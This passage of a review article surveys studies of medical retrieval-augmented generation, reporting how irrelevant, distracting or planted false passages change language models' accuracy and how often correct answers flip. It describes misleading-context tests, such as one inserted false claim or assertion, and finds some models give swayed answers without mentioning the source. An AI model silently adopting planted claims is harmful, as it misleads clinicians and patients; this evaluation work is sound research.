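|---|---|---|---|
| Top 16 passages that were relevant (%) | 28.1 | 15.5 | 21.8 |
| Questions with no relevant passage (%) | 25 | 37 | 31 |
| Must-have statements supported by at least one passage (%) | 53.6 | 27.8 | 40.7 |

This standard is strict because a passage with useful background but no must-have fact counts as irrelevant, so not all of the other 78% of passages were distracting. But for nearly a third of questions, none of the 16 passages given to the models contained a must-have fact.

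The models also cited many irrelevant passages and left out many relevant ones. Only 41.3% of the retrieved passages GPT-4o cited were relevant, compared with 43.0% for Llama. GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages it received, and Llama about a quarter.

With retrieval, the share of responses without factual errors fell from 68.0% to 62.0% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. The share of correct individual statements fell by less than two percentage points for both models.

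GPT-4o's six-point drop is a net loss of 12 responses out of 200. In an exact McNemar test, that would be significant at the 5% level only if about 30 or fewer responses had changed, counting both gains and losses, and the published figures don't include how many changed. The raters also agreed only moderately on factuality, with a score of 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Missing evidence and omitted facts

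The evidence on omissions is more informative. Kim and colleagues compared how well each model covered the same must-have statements with and without retrieval, and grouped the statements by what had happened to the supporting evidence.

| Supporting evidence | GPT-4o, closed-book (%) | GPT-4o, with retrieval (%) | Llama, closed-book (%) | Llama, with retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7 | 66.8 | 51.9 | 57.1 |
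| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2 | 58.8 | 52.0 | 50.7 |
| Not retrieved | 58.1 | 56.4 | 46.7 | 39.4 |

When the search missed the evidence for a fact, Llama became less likely to mention that fact, even though it had often mentioned it from memory. Readers could easily miss this harmful change, because a response can leave out a contraindication and still read well.

The search results were fixed before the model started writing, so the response can't have affected the bottom row. The split between cited and uncited evidence is harder to interpret. A model that leaves out a fact has no reason to cite a passage about it, so the omission could explain the missing citation rather than result from it.

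Irrelevant citations were linked to factual errors. When GPT-4o cited an irrelevant passage, 95.2% of its statements were correct, compared with 97.1% when it cited a relevant one. The gap was much wider for Llama, with 85.3% correct for irrelevant passages and 94.0% for relevant ones. The two groups contain different statements, so harder questions could have caused both the irrelevant citations and the errors. The ibuprofen and Poison Ivy cases are more direct evidence that the passages caused errors, because content from the passages appeared in the answers.

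### Exam questions and published cases

Kim and colleagues then tested nine models on 2,374 multiple-choice questions from five medical benchmarks, with 32 passages per question. These results are for conventional RAG, and a later section covers the team's improved version.

| Model | Closed-book (%) | With retrieval (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9 | 56.0 | +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0 | 66.7 | +0.7 |
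| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2 | 69.9 | −0.3 |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4 | 70.3 | −1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1 | 70.7 | −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | 75.8 | +0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3 | 75.6 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2 | 76.2 | −2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5 | 79.9 | −2.6 |

Retrieval lowered accuracy for six of the nine models. The weakest model gained the most, and the strongest lost the most. A straight line fitted to the nine results crosses zero at a closed-book accuracy of about 68%. The formula in the first section predicts a break-even point of this kind. Several of the changes are small enough to be due to chance, but the 95% interval for GPT-5.4's loss, 1.3 to 3.9 points, excludes zero. The researchers calculated the changes before rounding.

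GPT-5.4's accuracy fell more on 1,278 clinical cases published by the JAMA medical journals, from 85.4% to 80.4%. The other three models tested on these cases dropped by between 0.3 and 2.2 points, and those drops could be due to chance.

The effect of retrieval also differs between benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B gained 2.1 points on average, but its accuracy rose from 52.8% to 62.0% on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, and fell from 67.2% to 63.6% on MedQA, a set of US licensing questions. Llama-3.1-70B also gained on MedMCQA and lost on MedQA.

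If models had memorised the test questions, their closed-book scores would be too high and retrieval would look worse than it is. Kim and colleagues checked whether the models could complete test items from their opening words or reproduce a hidden answer option. Excluding the few items that failed this check did not materially change the results.

The team's last test used 2,019 private dermatology records from a US health system, and the models had to list possible diagnoses without any options to choose from. Retrieval raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B's first diagnosis by 8.2 percentage points but made little difference to Llama-3.1-70B's.

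### Five models, four collections and four retrievers

Nourbakhsh and colleagues covered more ways of searching, testing five open models on ten datasets with four retrievers and the top five passages. They searched PubMed abstracts, medical textbooks, Yahoo Answers posts, and patients' questions with doctors' replies from HealthCareMagic.

Their summary that retrieval usually changed results by no more than 1–2 points fits the seven open-ended datasets, where the largest average gain was 1.18 points on ROUGE-L. This metric scores the word sequences an answer shares with a reference, so like ROUGE-1 it measures wording rather than correctness. The main exception was BioASQ, whose questions experts had based on PubMed articles. Searching PubMed raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on it from 21.65 to 27.43.

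The summary is too mild for the three multiple-choice datasets. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Closed-book | PubMed | Textbooks | Yahoo Answers | HealthCareMagic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75.7 | 68.6 | 72.3 | 71.2 | 69.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8 | 80.9 | 80.5 | 79.9 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 81.4 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.6 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 84.0 | 84.6 |
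| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.4 | 86.9 | 83.6 | 86.5 | 82.3 |

Retrieval lowered accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations, and by more than two points in 12 of them. The choice of retriever mattered less. Averaged over the four collections, accuracy with the best and worst retrievers differed by at most about two points for every model. The medical retriever MedCPT did not consistently beat BM25.

On MedQA, Llama-3.1-70B scored 89.1% closed-book, 81.1% with medical textbooks and 91.7% with Yahoo Answers. The paper does not explain why textbooks lowered accuracy while web posts by the general public raised it, and the reason is not obvious.

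The baselines are also much higher than those of Kim and colleagues. Llama-3.1-8B scored 80.8% closed-book on MedMCQA here, compared with 52.8% in their test. Retrieval lowered the 80.8% to between 74% and 76%, but raised the 52.8% to 62%. Both teams drew random samples of at least 500 questions, so chance can't explain a 28-point gap. The prompts or the scoring probably differed. Retrieval can therefore seem to help or hurt the same model on the same benchmark, depending on how researchers run the test.

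### Twenty unrelated documents

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also tested what happens when the right evidence is present but surrounded by unrelated text. They used PubMedQA, whose questions are answered yes, no or maybe. They selected 100 questions for which a language model judged that each of four retrievers had found enough information to answer the question. They then added 20 unrelated documents to the retrieved ones. These are the results with BM25.

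| Model | Closed-book (%) | Relevant passages (%) | Same, plus 20 unrelated documents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41 | 58 | 30 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41 | 66 | 26 |
| Mistral-7B | 46 | 51 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41 | 38 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38 | 35 | 25 |

Adding the unrelated documents lowered Llama-3.1-70B's score by 40 points, to 15 points below its closed-book score. With the other retrievers, too, every model did worse with the added documents than with no documents.

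A strict instruction is an unlikely cause, because the study's prompt told the model to "use the following retrieved passages to help answer the question" and did not forbid it from using memory.

The size of the loss is less certain than its direction, because with 100 questions each score has a margin of error of about nine or ten points. Random guessing among three answers would get about a third right, so the closed-book scores were only a little above chance and the scores with unrelated documents were slightly below it. The below-chance scores may mean that the models often answered "maybe" or gave replies that couldn't be scored, as happened in some of the experiments with random passages.

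The 20 added documents were four times the number the system had retrieved, though the paper describes them as "small amounts of distracting context". Random passages did much less harm in Mazuryk and colleagues' revised settings, where the gold passage was always next to the question. The PubMedQA test mixed the unrelated documents in with the retrieved ones, so the position of the evidence may explain part of the difference.

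### Where retrieval raised accuracy

Early results for medical RAG were more encouraging. *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2024) introduced MIRAGE, a set of five multiple-choice medical datasets. According to Nourbakhsh and colleagues, the paper tested 41 combinations of collections, retrievers and models, and the largest accuracy gain from retrieval was 18% over prompting the model to reason step by step. The models included GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-70B, which answer fewer medical questions correctly without retrieval than current models do, so there were more wrong answers for retrieval to correct.

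The largest gain among the studies here was on questions about two German guidelines, one on narrowed neck arteries and one on acute stroke. Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, split the guidelines into 770 chunks and gave GPT-4o-mini the five chunks closest to each of 85 questions. Two specialists rated the answers without knowing which system had written them.

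| GPT-4o-mini | Correct | Inaccurate | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 17 (20.0%) | 40 (47.1%) | 28 (32.9%) |
| With retrieval | 49 (57.6%) | 23 (27.1%) | 13 (15.3%) |

This was the only model they tested without retrieval. Even the best model with retrieval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered only 70.6% of the questions fully correctly. Across four models, the team traced 80% of the wrong answers to retrieval. Some involved confusion between surgery to clear a narrowed neck artery and a stent to hold it open, which is typical of distracting passages. Others came from tables that the system couldn't read.

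*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* found smaller gains in its paired test, in which five models answered 50 questions with and without the German oral cancer guideline. Retrieval raised scores by an average of 0.64 on a five-point accuracy scale. Mistral Small 3.2 gained 0.94, Qwen3-Next-80B gained 0.86 and GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.72. The stronger models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5, gained 0.36 and 0.30, which could be due to chance. Models that already score near the top also have less room to improve.

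Retrieval cut the share of responses containing a false or invented claim from 42% to 4%, and from 28% to 4% for GPT-5. Retrieval also made answers much shorter, but that doesn't explain the drop. The questions probably explain part of it, because 39 of the 50 asked for specific guideline content or the strength of a recommendation. The prompt also called for recommendation grades where possible, and a model without the guideline often had to guess the grade or leave it out.

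The researchers acknowledge a weakness in their scoring. The experts could tell which answers had used retrieval 98.5% of the time, so the team relied on an automated judge, Claude Sonnet 5, which wasn't told which model wrote an answer or whether it had used retrieval. But they had validated the judge against those same experts, so it may share their bias. The search logs, which don't depend on anyone's opinion, show that the system found the right part of the guideline for 92% of questions.

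Retrieval also helped in *MRAG* (2026), a benchmark in English and Chinese, where it improved reliability in all four groups of biomedical tasks. Larger models benefited more, whereas Kim and colleagues found that retrieval hurt the strongest models most.

### When a guideline does not help

Retrieving from authoritative guidelines doesn't always raise accuracy. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, retrieval slightly lowered both models' scores, even though the collection held major guidelines from US, European and World Health Organization sources. The prompt told the models to say if the excerpts were insufficient and then to answer using their best medical judgement, but they did not always go on to answer. One reply to a question about the main types of cell that HIV infects said only that the excerpts did not contain this information. A model probably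 knows this basic biology, but a treatment guideline is unlikely to explain it. Permission to use memory sharply reduced copying in the tests with false sentences, but it did not always lead the models to answer from memory here.

After the researchers removed questions the guidelines did not cover, both Llama-3.1-8B and MedGemma-27B, a medical model, had mixed results with retrieval. MedGemma gained on standard patient-level questions but lost on basic facts and complex cases. GPT-4o, which graded both models' answers, often faulted them for sticking to the excerpts instead of answering the question. The benchmark had only 10 to 21 questions in each category even before this removal, so the differences between categories are tentative.

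Rewthamrongsris, Thongchotchat and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, tested models on 28 true/false questions about which dental patients need antibiotics to prevent a dangerous heart infection. The questions were based on the 2021 American Heart Association guideline, which also supplied the retrieved passages. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with or without retrieval, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower with it. When the prompt began "You are an experienced dentist", retrieval slightly raised GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores, and only Claude still scored lower with it.

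None of these differences was statistically significant, and each question was worth 3.6 points. The closed-book scores came from an earlier study by the same group, *Accuracy of large language models for infective endocarditis prophylaxis in dental procedures*, so the two conditions were not tested side by side. The scoring counted refusals and uncertain replies as wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 42.1% with retrieval, below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that many of its lost points may have come from such replies. The study is therefore weak evidence that retrieval led the models to give false answers.

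### What the model lacks and the collection holds

Retrieval corrects a wrong answer only if the model lacks a fact, the collection contains it, the search finds it and the model uses it. The two German guideline studies came close to meeting the first three conditions. Their questions came from the guidelines, which contained details the models often didn't know, and the collections were small enough to search well.

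Retrieval did less well on the exam benchmarks, where strong models already knew most of the answers and the searches often missed the essential facts. Kim and colleagues suggest that the knowledge the strongest models still lack is more specialised and therefore harder to find. They didn't test this, but it fits the pattern across their nine models.

Researchers disagree about which condition fails most often. Vach and colleagues blame the search for most wrong answers, but they looked for the causes of errors only in the retrieval arm, and a failed search before a wrong answer doesn't mean that the model would have been right without retrieval. Nourbakhsh and colleagues argue that the main problem is how models use the evidence. The best support for this view is that neither Qwen model improved on PubMedQA when its passages held enough information. However, a language model judged whether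 the passages held enough, and Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the use of evidence directly. The main problem may differ between systems.

Better use of evidence could also explain why larger models benefited more in *MRAG*. A large model may have fewer gaps in its knowledge but gain more from a good passage. In the PubMedQA test, both Llama models started at 41%, and with relevant passages from BM25 the larger reached 66% and the smaller 58%. The Qwen models showed no such difference.

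Neither public benchmarks nor guideline tests closely resemble everyday use. Kim and colleagues point out that the strongest reasons for using retrieval in medicine are new guidelines, a hospital's own protocols and patients' records, which public benchmarks rarely include. Guideline tests, by contrast, favor retrieval because nearly every question has an answer in the collection.

Whether retrieval raises or lowers overall accuracy depends on the mix of questions. Suppose that it raises accuracy from 20% to 58% on questions about a hospital's own protocols and lowers it from 85% to 80% on general medical questions. These figures are close to the results for GPT-4o-mini on the German guidelines and GPT-5.4 on the JAMA cases. If 30% of questions concern the protocols, overall accuracy rises from 65.5% to 73.4%. If only 5% do, it falls from 81.8% to 78.9%. The two effects cancel when about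 12% of questions concern the protocols. Even when overall accuracy rises, retrieval still lowers accuracy on the general questions by five points. A later section covers systems that retrieve only when they need to.

### How many answers flipped?

None of these studies reports how many correct answers retrieval made wrong or how many wrong answers it corrected. Kim and colleagues come closest, because they compare coverage of the same facts with and without retrieval, but they report averages for groups of facts. The oral cancer benchmark pairs its answers by question and reports average differences in score. The HIV study gives mean scores, and the others give overall accuracy or word overlap for each arm.

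A net loss still sets a minimum for the flip rate, which is the loss divided by closed-book accuracy.

| Test | Right closed-book (%) | Right with retrieval (%) | Lowest possible flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: GPT-4o, responses free of factual errors | 68.0 | 62.0 | 8.8 |
| Kim and colleagues: GPT-5.4, JAMA cases | 85.4 | 80.4 | 5.9 |
| Nourbakhsh and colleagues: Mistral-7B, multiple choice with PubMed | 75.7 | 68.6 | 9.4 |
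| Nourbakhsh and colleagues: Llama-3.1-70B, BM25 plus 20 unrelated documents | 41.0 | 26.0 | 36.6 |
| Vach and colleagues: GPT-4o-mini, German guidelines | 20.0 | 57.6 | 0 |

The true rates could be much higher than these minimums. In the German guideline study, anywhere from none to all 17 of the correct closed-book answers could have been lost. The minimums also include any answers that changed by chance or became abstentions.

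Other researchers could count the flips in at least two of these studies without running new tests. Kim and colleagues have released their expert annotations for the 200 questions, and the HIV team has released its models' answers and scores with and without retrieval.

A simple count would still treat all flips as equally serious. In *Re*, a letter about the endocarditis study, Mourão and Juliasse (2026) argue that evaluators should separate undertreatment from overtreatment. If a model wrongly classes a patient with an artificial heart valve as low-risk, the patient may go without antibiotics that could prevent a life-threatening infection. Recommending antibiotics to a low-risk patient is usually a much less dangerous mistake.

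## Do larger models and reasoning models resist bad passages?

Larger models usually change a correct answer less often than smaller ones when a passage supports a wrong answer. But they also answer more questions correctly without passages, so they can lose just as many correct answers in total. In the first section's notation, this loss is af, closed-book accuracy times the flip rate.

With that section's invented flip and repair rates, a model with 90% closed-book accuracy loses about 7 points overall when it uses retrieval. It loses 10.3 points to flips, compared with 5.7 for a model with 50% accuracy. The stronger model would need a flip rate of 6.3% instead of 11.4% to lose only as many points to flips as the weaker one, and a rate of 3.3% for retrieval to leave its accuracy unchanged. This may partly explain why GPT-5.4 lost more than weaker models in the previous section's medical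 tests.

### More passages and different orders

The same arithmetic explains why Cao and colleagues at Bloomberg and the University of Michigan found Llama-3.1-8B more robust than Llama-3.1-70B, although the larger model answered more questions correctly. The gap came mainly from the no-degradation rate. For answers that are simply right or wrong, that rate equals 1 − af, so it measures total loss. The 70B model could therefore have a lower flip rate than the 8B model and still score worse.

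The team also varied the number of passages from 5 to 100 and put them in ranked, reversed or random order. Their size measure is the share of cases in which a longer list does at least as well as every shorter one. Their order measure is 1 − 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of scores across the three orders. A question scores 1 if the order makes no difference and about 0.06 if the answer is right in some orders and wrong in others.

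All 11 models, released in 2024 and early 2025, also scored above 80% on these two measures, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. An order score of 80% still means that reordering the same passages changed whether the answer was right in about one case in five.

Most models' average accuracy rose as the list of passages grew, even though longer lists turned some right answers wrong. GPT-4o and o3-mini did best with the passages in ranked order. The other models did slightly better in reverse order, which puts the highest-ranked passages next to the question. Mistral-Large beat o3-mini without retrieval, but with retrieval it scored below both o3-mini and its own score without retrieval.

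### Reasoning models in long, noisy prompts

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven of them in *Lost in the Noise*, using 11 datasets that covered retrieval, reasoning, tool use and alignment (social bias and signs of a drive for self-preservation). They posed each question under four conditions: by itself, with random documents, with unrelated chat history, and with a hard distractor that resembled the question but did not help answer it. Most distractors were longer than 12,000 tokens, far longer than a typical retrieved passage.

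The table averages the scores on the three retrieval datasets, SealQA, MultihopRAG and Musique.

| Model | No distractor (%) | Random documents (%) | Hard distractor (%) | Loss with a hard one (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79.0 | 77.0 | 44.8 | 34.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 74.5 | 68.3 | 45.2 | 29.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.1 | 67.1 | 58.1 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 70.1 | 53.7 | 57.3 | 12.8 |
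| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 66.2 | 58.4 | 25.6 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 64.8 | 58.1 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56.3 | 49.4 | 18.4 | 37.9 |

The three smallest models lost a lot, but so did Gemini-2.5-Pro, the strongest model on clean questions. The losses also varied by dataset. Gemini-2.5-Pro lost 51 points on MultihopRAG and less than 2 on SealQA, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 7 on MultihopRAG and 19 on SealQA.

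The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, comes from the 8-billion-parameter model and depends on how the team averaged its scores. They used a harmonic mean, which a single very low score can drag down, and this model scored 0.8% on a customer-service task. An ordinary average of its 11 scores falls from 48.5% to 26.8%, a drop of about 45%. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, an ordinary average reduces the reported drop from 38% to 29%. On most datasets, the team also counted a question as correct if any of several sampled answers was right, so a distractor could make most of a model's answers wrong without lowering its score.

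To isolate the effect of size, Lee and colleagues compared six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models' scores generally fell less, with the clearest improvement between 4 and 8 billion parameters, but the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models had nearly identical results. In the second section's gold-passage test, a hard distracting passage also lowered a 70B Llama model's score less than a 3B one's, though the larger model still lost 6 points.

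The team generated five answers to each question, sorted them by length and compared the accuracy of the shorter and longer ones. With hard distractors, the longer answers were less accurate on all four datasets. Without distractors, they were more accurate on two datasets and less accurate on the other two. Reasoning was also longer, and accuracy lower, when the distractors were more similar to the question. These results don't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors, because a model that is already confused may write more. An experiment that set the amount of reasoning in advance would test this better.

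The attention analysis has the same limitation. Qwen3-4B-Thinking answered simple arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant numbers, and gave far more attention to the padding when it answered wrongly. The earlier experiments that altered attention heads are stronger evidence of cause.

Recognising a bad passage does not always stop a model from using it. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, with Qwen3's reasoning mode turned off. The models were given true passages about the wrong year, place or entity, such as a state's minimum wage a year after the date in the question. These passages changed 29.3% of correct closed-book answers to the passage's answer, compared with 75.4% for false passages. When asked separately, the models recognised only 62.4% of the true passages as not applying to the question. Even when they recognised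 the mismatch, they chose the passage's answer 20.3% of the time.

### A test on a PTSD therapy guideline

Potluri, Rasgon and colleagues (2025) wrote 33 questions for *CARE-RAG* about Written Exposure Therapy, a brief treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. Each question came with passages that supported the answer, with the same passages plus distracting ones, or with only misleading ones. The researchers say they tested 20 models but list scores for 18. They don't separate those scores by type of passage, so the results can't show which models resisted the misleading passages.

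The multiple-choice questions were also too easy to separate the models. Thirteen of the 18 scored 100%, including Gemma-2-2B, one of the smallest. The ten yes/no questions were harder, but size didn't predict the scores. GPT-3.5-Turbo got 90%, while GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Pro got 70%.

One reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, scored 22% on multiple choice and 0% on yes/no questions. An automated judge rated its reasoning as well supported by the passages, so the scores were probably low because its replies were in a form the scoring couldn't read. A psychologist and a psychiatrist who reviewed the answers found that many models mistakenly said a therapist may give feedback on the patient's writing in the first session, which the treatment generally avoids.

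### One false sentence in a medical question

The largest medical tests of this problem add one false sentence to the question instead of a retrieved passage. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) wrote false claims supporting the wrong options of 10,932 medical questions. Adding one such claim cut average accuracy across 11 model configurations from 71.1% to 38.0% and turned 51.5% of correct answers wrong.

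For four models, the team also varied how much reasoning the model did. The table gives the results for three of them. The last column is closed-book accuracy multiplied by the flip rate.

| Model and reasoning level | Right without the claim (%) | Correct answers lost (%) | Points lost to flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, none | 74.9 | 39.6 | 29.7 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 81.3 | 36.1 | 29.3 |
| Gemini-3.1-pro, low | 83.1 | 61.7 | 51.3 |
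| Gemini-3.1-pro, high | 83.5 | 65.0 | 54.3 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, minimal | 71.0 | 37.5 | 26.6 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, medium | 77.6 | 54.0 | 41.9 |

More reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's flip rate, but the model also had more correct answers to lose, so its total loss barely changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6's flip rate also fell, from 42.6% to 39.9%. Both Gemini models flipped more often when they reasoned more. These results suggest that the effect of reasoning depends on the model. They are better evidence than the comparison of long and short answers because the researchers set the reasoning level themselves.

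GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-pro were also close in accuracy without a false claim, but Gemini lost nearly twice as large a share of its correct answers when one was added. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports a similar split for news questions with false premises. Four chatbots scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions, but from 19% (GPT-5) to 70% (Grok 4) on questions with a false premise.

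Some of the medical answers counted as wrong after the false claim was added may not be real errors. A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed a sample of the questions with the claim included and judged the original answer still correct in only 84.3% of cases.

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, used 8,627 of the same questions to compare two kinds of sentence. One was fabricated evidence, a false clinical claim that supported a wrong option. The other was a bare assertion that only named that option, as in "The correct answer is D." They tested three reasoning models, R1-14B (a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1), gpt-oss-120b (a larger open model), and GPT-5.4.

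| Model | Chose the false option, nothing added (%) | Same, fabricated evidence (%) | Same, bare assertion (%) | Accuracy lost, evidence (points) | Accuracy lost, assertion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 12 | 63 | 73 | 27.8 | 34.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8 | 43 | 62 | 24.0 | 36.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 21 | 49 | 12.8 | 34.1 |

GPT-5.4 resisted fabricated evidence much better than the other two models and lost the least accuracy. It also had the lowest flip rate against a bare assertion, switching to the false option on 43.5% of the questions it had answered correctly, compared with 66.6% for R1-14B. But GPT-5.4 had initially answered 78.1% of all questions correctly, compared with 47.4% for R1-14B, so both models lost 34 points of accuracy. The three models differ in training as well as size, so the comparison can't show which of these made GPT-5.4 more resistant.

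Random variation between runs explains little of this. Linzmayer and Elhadad reran R1-14B, with nothing added, on 444 questions it had answered correctly, and 20.5% of its answers became wrong. But only 5.2% matched the option the false sentences promoted, compared with 69.4% after fabricated evidence and 86.0% after an assertion.

The effect of an assertion depended heavily on its apparent source. Attributing it to a clinical guideline or similar authority raised GPT-5.4's choice of the false option by 71 points, compared with 53 when no source was given and only 4 when it was attributed to the patient. Patients' claims also had much less effect on the other two models, and Zhou, Zou and colleagues found the same pattern on the full benchmark. This is worrying for medical RAG, which retrieves mostly from guidelines, textbooks and research papers.

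These rates do not apply directly to retrieved passages. A guideline or abstract is unlikely to contain the sentence "The correct answer is D", so the results for fabricated evidence are the closer match. Those results also depend on the set-up. GPT-5.4 at the same reasoning level lost 19.3% of its correct answers to fabricated evidence in the test by Linzmayer and Elhadad, but 36.1% on the full benchmark with a different prompt.

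Retrieved passages also usually arrive together. In a second version of the benchmark, Zhou, Zou and colleagues gave the models a true statement supporting the correct option and a false statement supporting each wrong one. Average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as the 71.1% without added statements. Accuracy held steady even though 18.7% of correct answers became wrong, because nearly the same number of wrong answers became correct.

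### Does the answer reveal what swayed it?

A clinician could catch some of these errors if the answer mentioned the added sentence. For 1,153 of the questions, Linzmayer and Elhadad had GPT-4.1 check whether each response mentioned the sentence. A human annotator agreed with GPT-4.1's labels on 97% of a sample.

| Model | Evidence not mentioned (%) | False option chosen in those responses (%) | Assertion not mentioned (%) | False option chosen in those responses (%) |
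|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 10 | 9 | 73 | 88 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 54 | 15 | 93 | 72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52 | 2 | 87 | 61 |

When a false claim came with fabricated evidence, responses that didn't mention the claim had usually resisted it, but when the claim was stated without evidence, not mentioning it suggested that the model had accepted it. In the latter case, more than half of GPT-5.4's responses gave the false answer without mentioning the sentence that had suggested it.

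Reasoning traces mentioned the added sentence more often, omitting it in only 2% to 19% of cases. But OpenAI does not release GPT-5.4's full traces, so this check works only for the other two models. The researchers then had a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, look for answers influenced by something outside the clinical evidence. When it read gpt-oss-120b's traces, it caught 78% of these answers and wrongly flagged 5% of normal ones. From the responses alone, it caught at most 32%. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers wrote its instructions after studying the same data.

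The false sentence can influence a reasoning trace that never mentions it. To find where in the trace this influence appears, Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 such traces from R1-14B that had all ended in the false answer. They cut each trace at several points and gave the model the original question and the reasoning before the cut, without the false sentence. The model then finished the answer 30 times from each cut. Any remaining tendency towards the false answer therefore had to come from the reasoning already written.

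After fabricated evidence, the false answer typically became as likely as not about 35% of the way through the reasoning trace, compared with 72% after a bare assertion. Evidence seems to affect the reasoning early, while an assertion seems to have most of its effect near the conclusion. However, the late rise after an assertion may partly reflect that models often commit to an answer late, and the study had no traces from unaltered questions for comparison. The study also covers only one small model.

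### Newer models and models that search

In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a setup closer to retrieval and test more recent models. They edited one statement in a passage to support a wrong answer, then counted how often each model switched from a correct closed-book answer to that wrong answer. They used two prompts, one that made the documents the main source of truth, even where they seemed mistaken, and one that let the model's own knowledge override them. The table shows results for six of their 15 systems on 1,000 English-language MedQA questions, with points lost calculated as before.

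| Model | Right closed-book (%) | Misled, documents first (%) | Points lost | Misled, own knowledge allowed (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 91.2 | 21.4 | 19.5 | 9.8 | 8.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.5 | 18.7 | 16.9 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| HY4-Preview | 84.2 | 27.8 | 23.4 | 13.4 | 11.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.8 | 36.9 | 23.2 | 20.6 | 12.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 58.3 | 41.7 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 14.2 |
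| Search-R1 | 59.7 | 52.6 | 31.4 | 43.8 | 26.1 |

GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 had lower flip rates and lost fewer answers in total than the small open models. HY4-Preview had a lower flip rate than Gemma-2-9B, but it lost as many points with the documents-first prompt. The true flip rates are probably somewhat higher for all of these models, because the count leaves out abstentions and any wrong answer other than the planted one.

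Even GPT-5.6 lost about a tenth of its correct answers when it was allowed to ignore the documents. Such rates depend heavily on the documents and instructions, so the much higher rates for GPT-5.5 in earlier sections do not mean that it is several times easier to mislead than GPT-5.6.

The study included four models trained specifically to run searches, one of which was Search-R1. On average, these four were misled more often than the other groups, even when the prompt allowed them to use their own knowledge. The researchers turned off live search and gave every system the same evidence, so the result reflects how these models read passages, not how well they search. The search training may not be the cause, since the models also differ in other ways.

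Two studies that let models use tools found opposite results. In one, Lee and colleagues gave reasoning models tools such as a retriever and a calculator. The tools raised scores on clean questions, but when the prompt contained distractors, the models did worse with tools than without them. The researchers think the models relied too heavily on tool results and carried early mistakes into later steps, though they did not test these explanations separately.

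Zhou, Zou and colleagues had Gemini-3.1-pro search the web, check its sources and cite them on a set of especially hard medical questions. The share of correct answers it lost to a false claim fell from 81.5% to 16.1%. With the same tools, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite still lost 40.7%. The results of the two studies may differ because a search can refute a specific false claim, while a long irrelevant document gives the model nothing to check, but the studies also used different models and instructions.

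A strong model can also resist bad passages by barely using any of the retrieved passages. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered scientific questions from noisy search results and scored better on the official leaderboard than the team's own pipeline. But many of their claims did not come from the documents they cited. GPT-5.5 scored 0.417 out of 1 for faithfulness to its citations, and the team concluded that both models had answered mostly from what they learned in training. A clinician checking such an answer might find it correct but unsupported by its references.

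None of these studies measured flips in models newer than the GPT-5.6 generation. Wang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to help prepare and screen their questions but did not test either model on them.

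## Can bad passages be removed before the model reads them?

Misleading passages make even strong models get some questions wrong that they would otherwise answer correctly, so developers also try to keep bad passages out of the prompt. They can search with a better query, improve the ranking, filter out passages that don't help, or cut sentences from the text that remains. Each step adds computation and can lose evidence the model needs.

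### A better query

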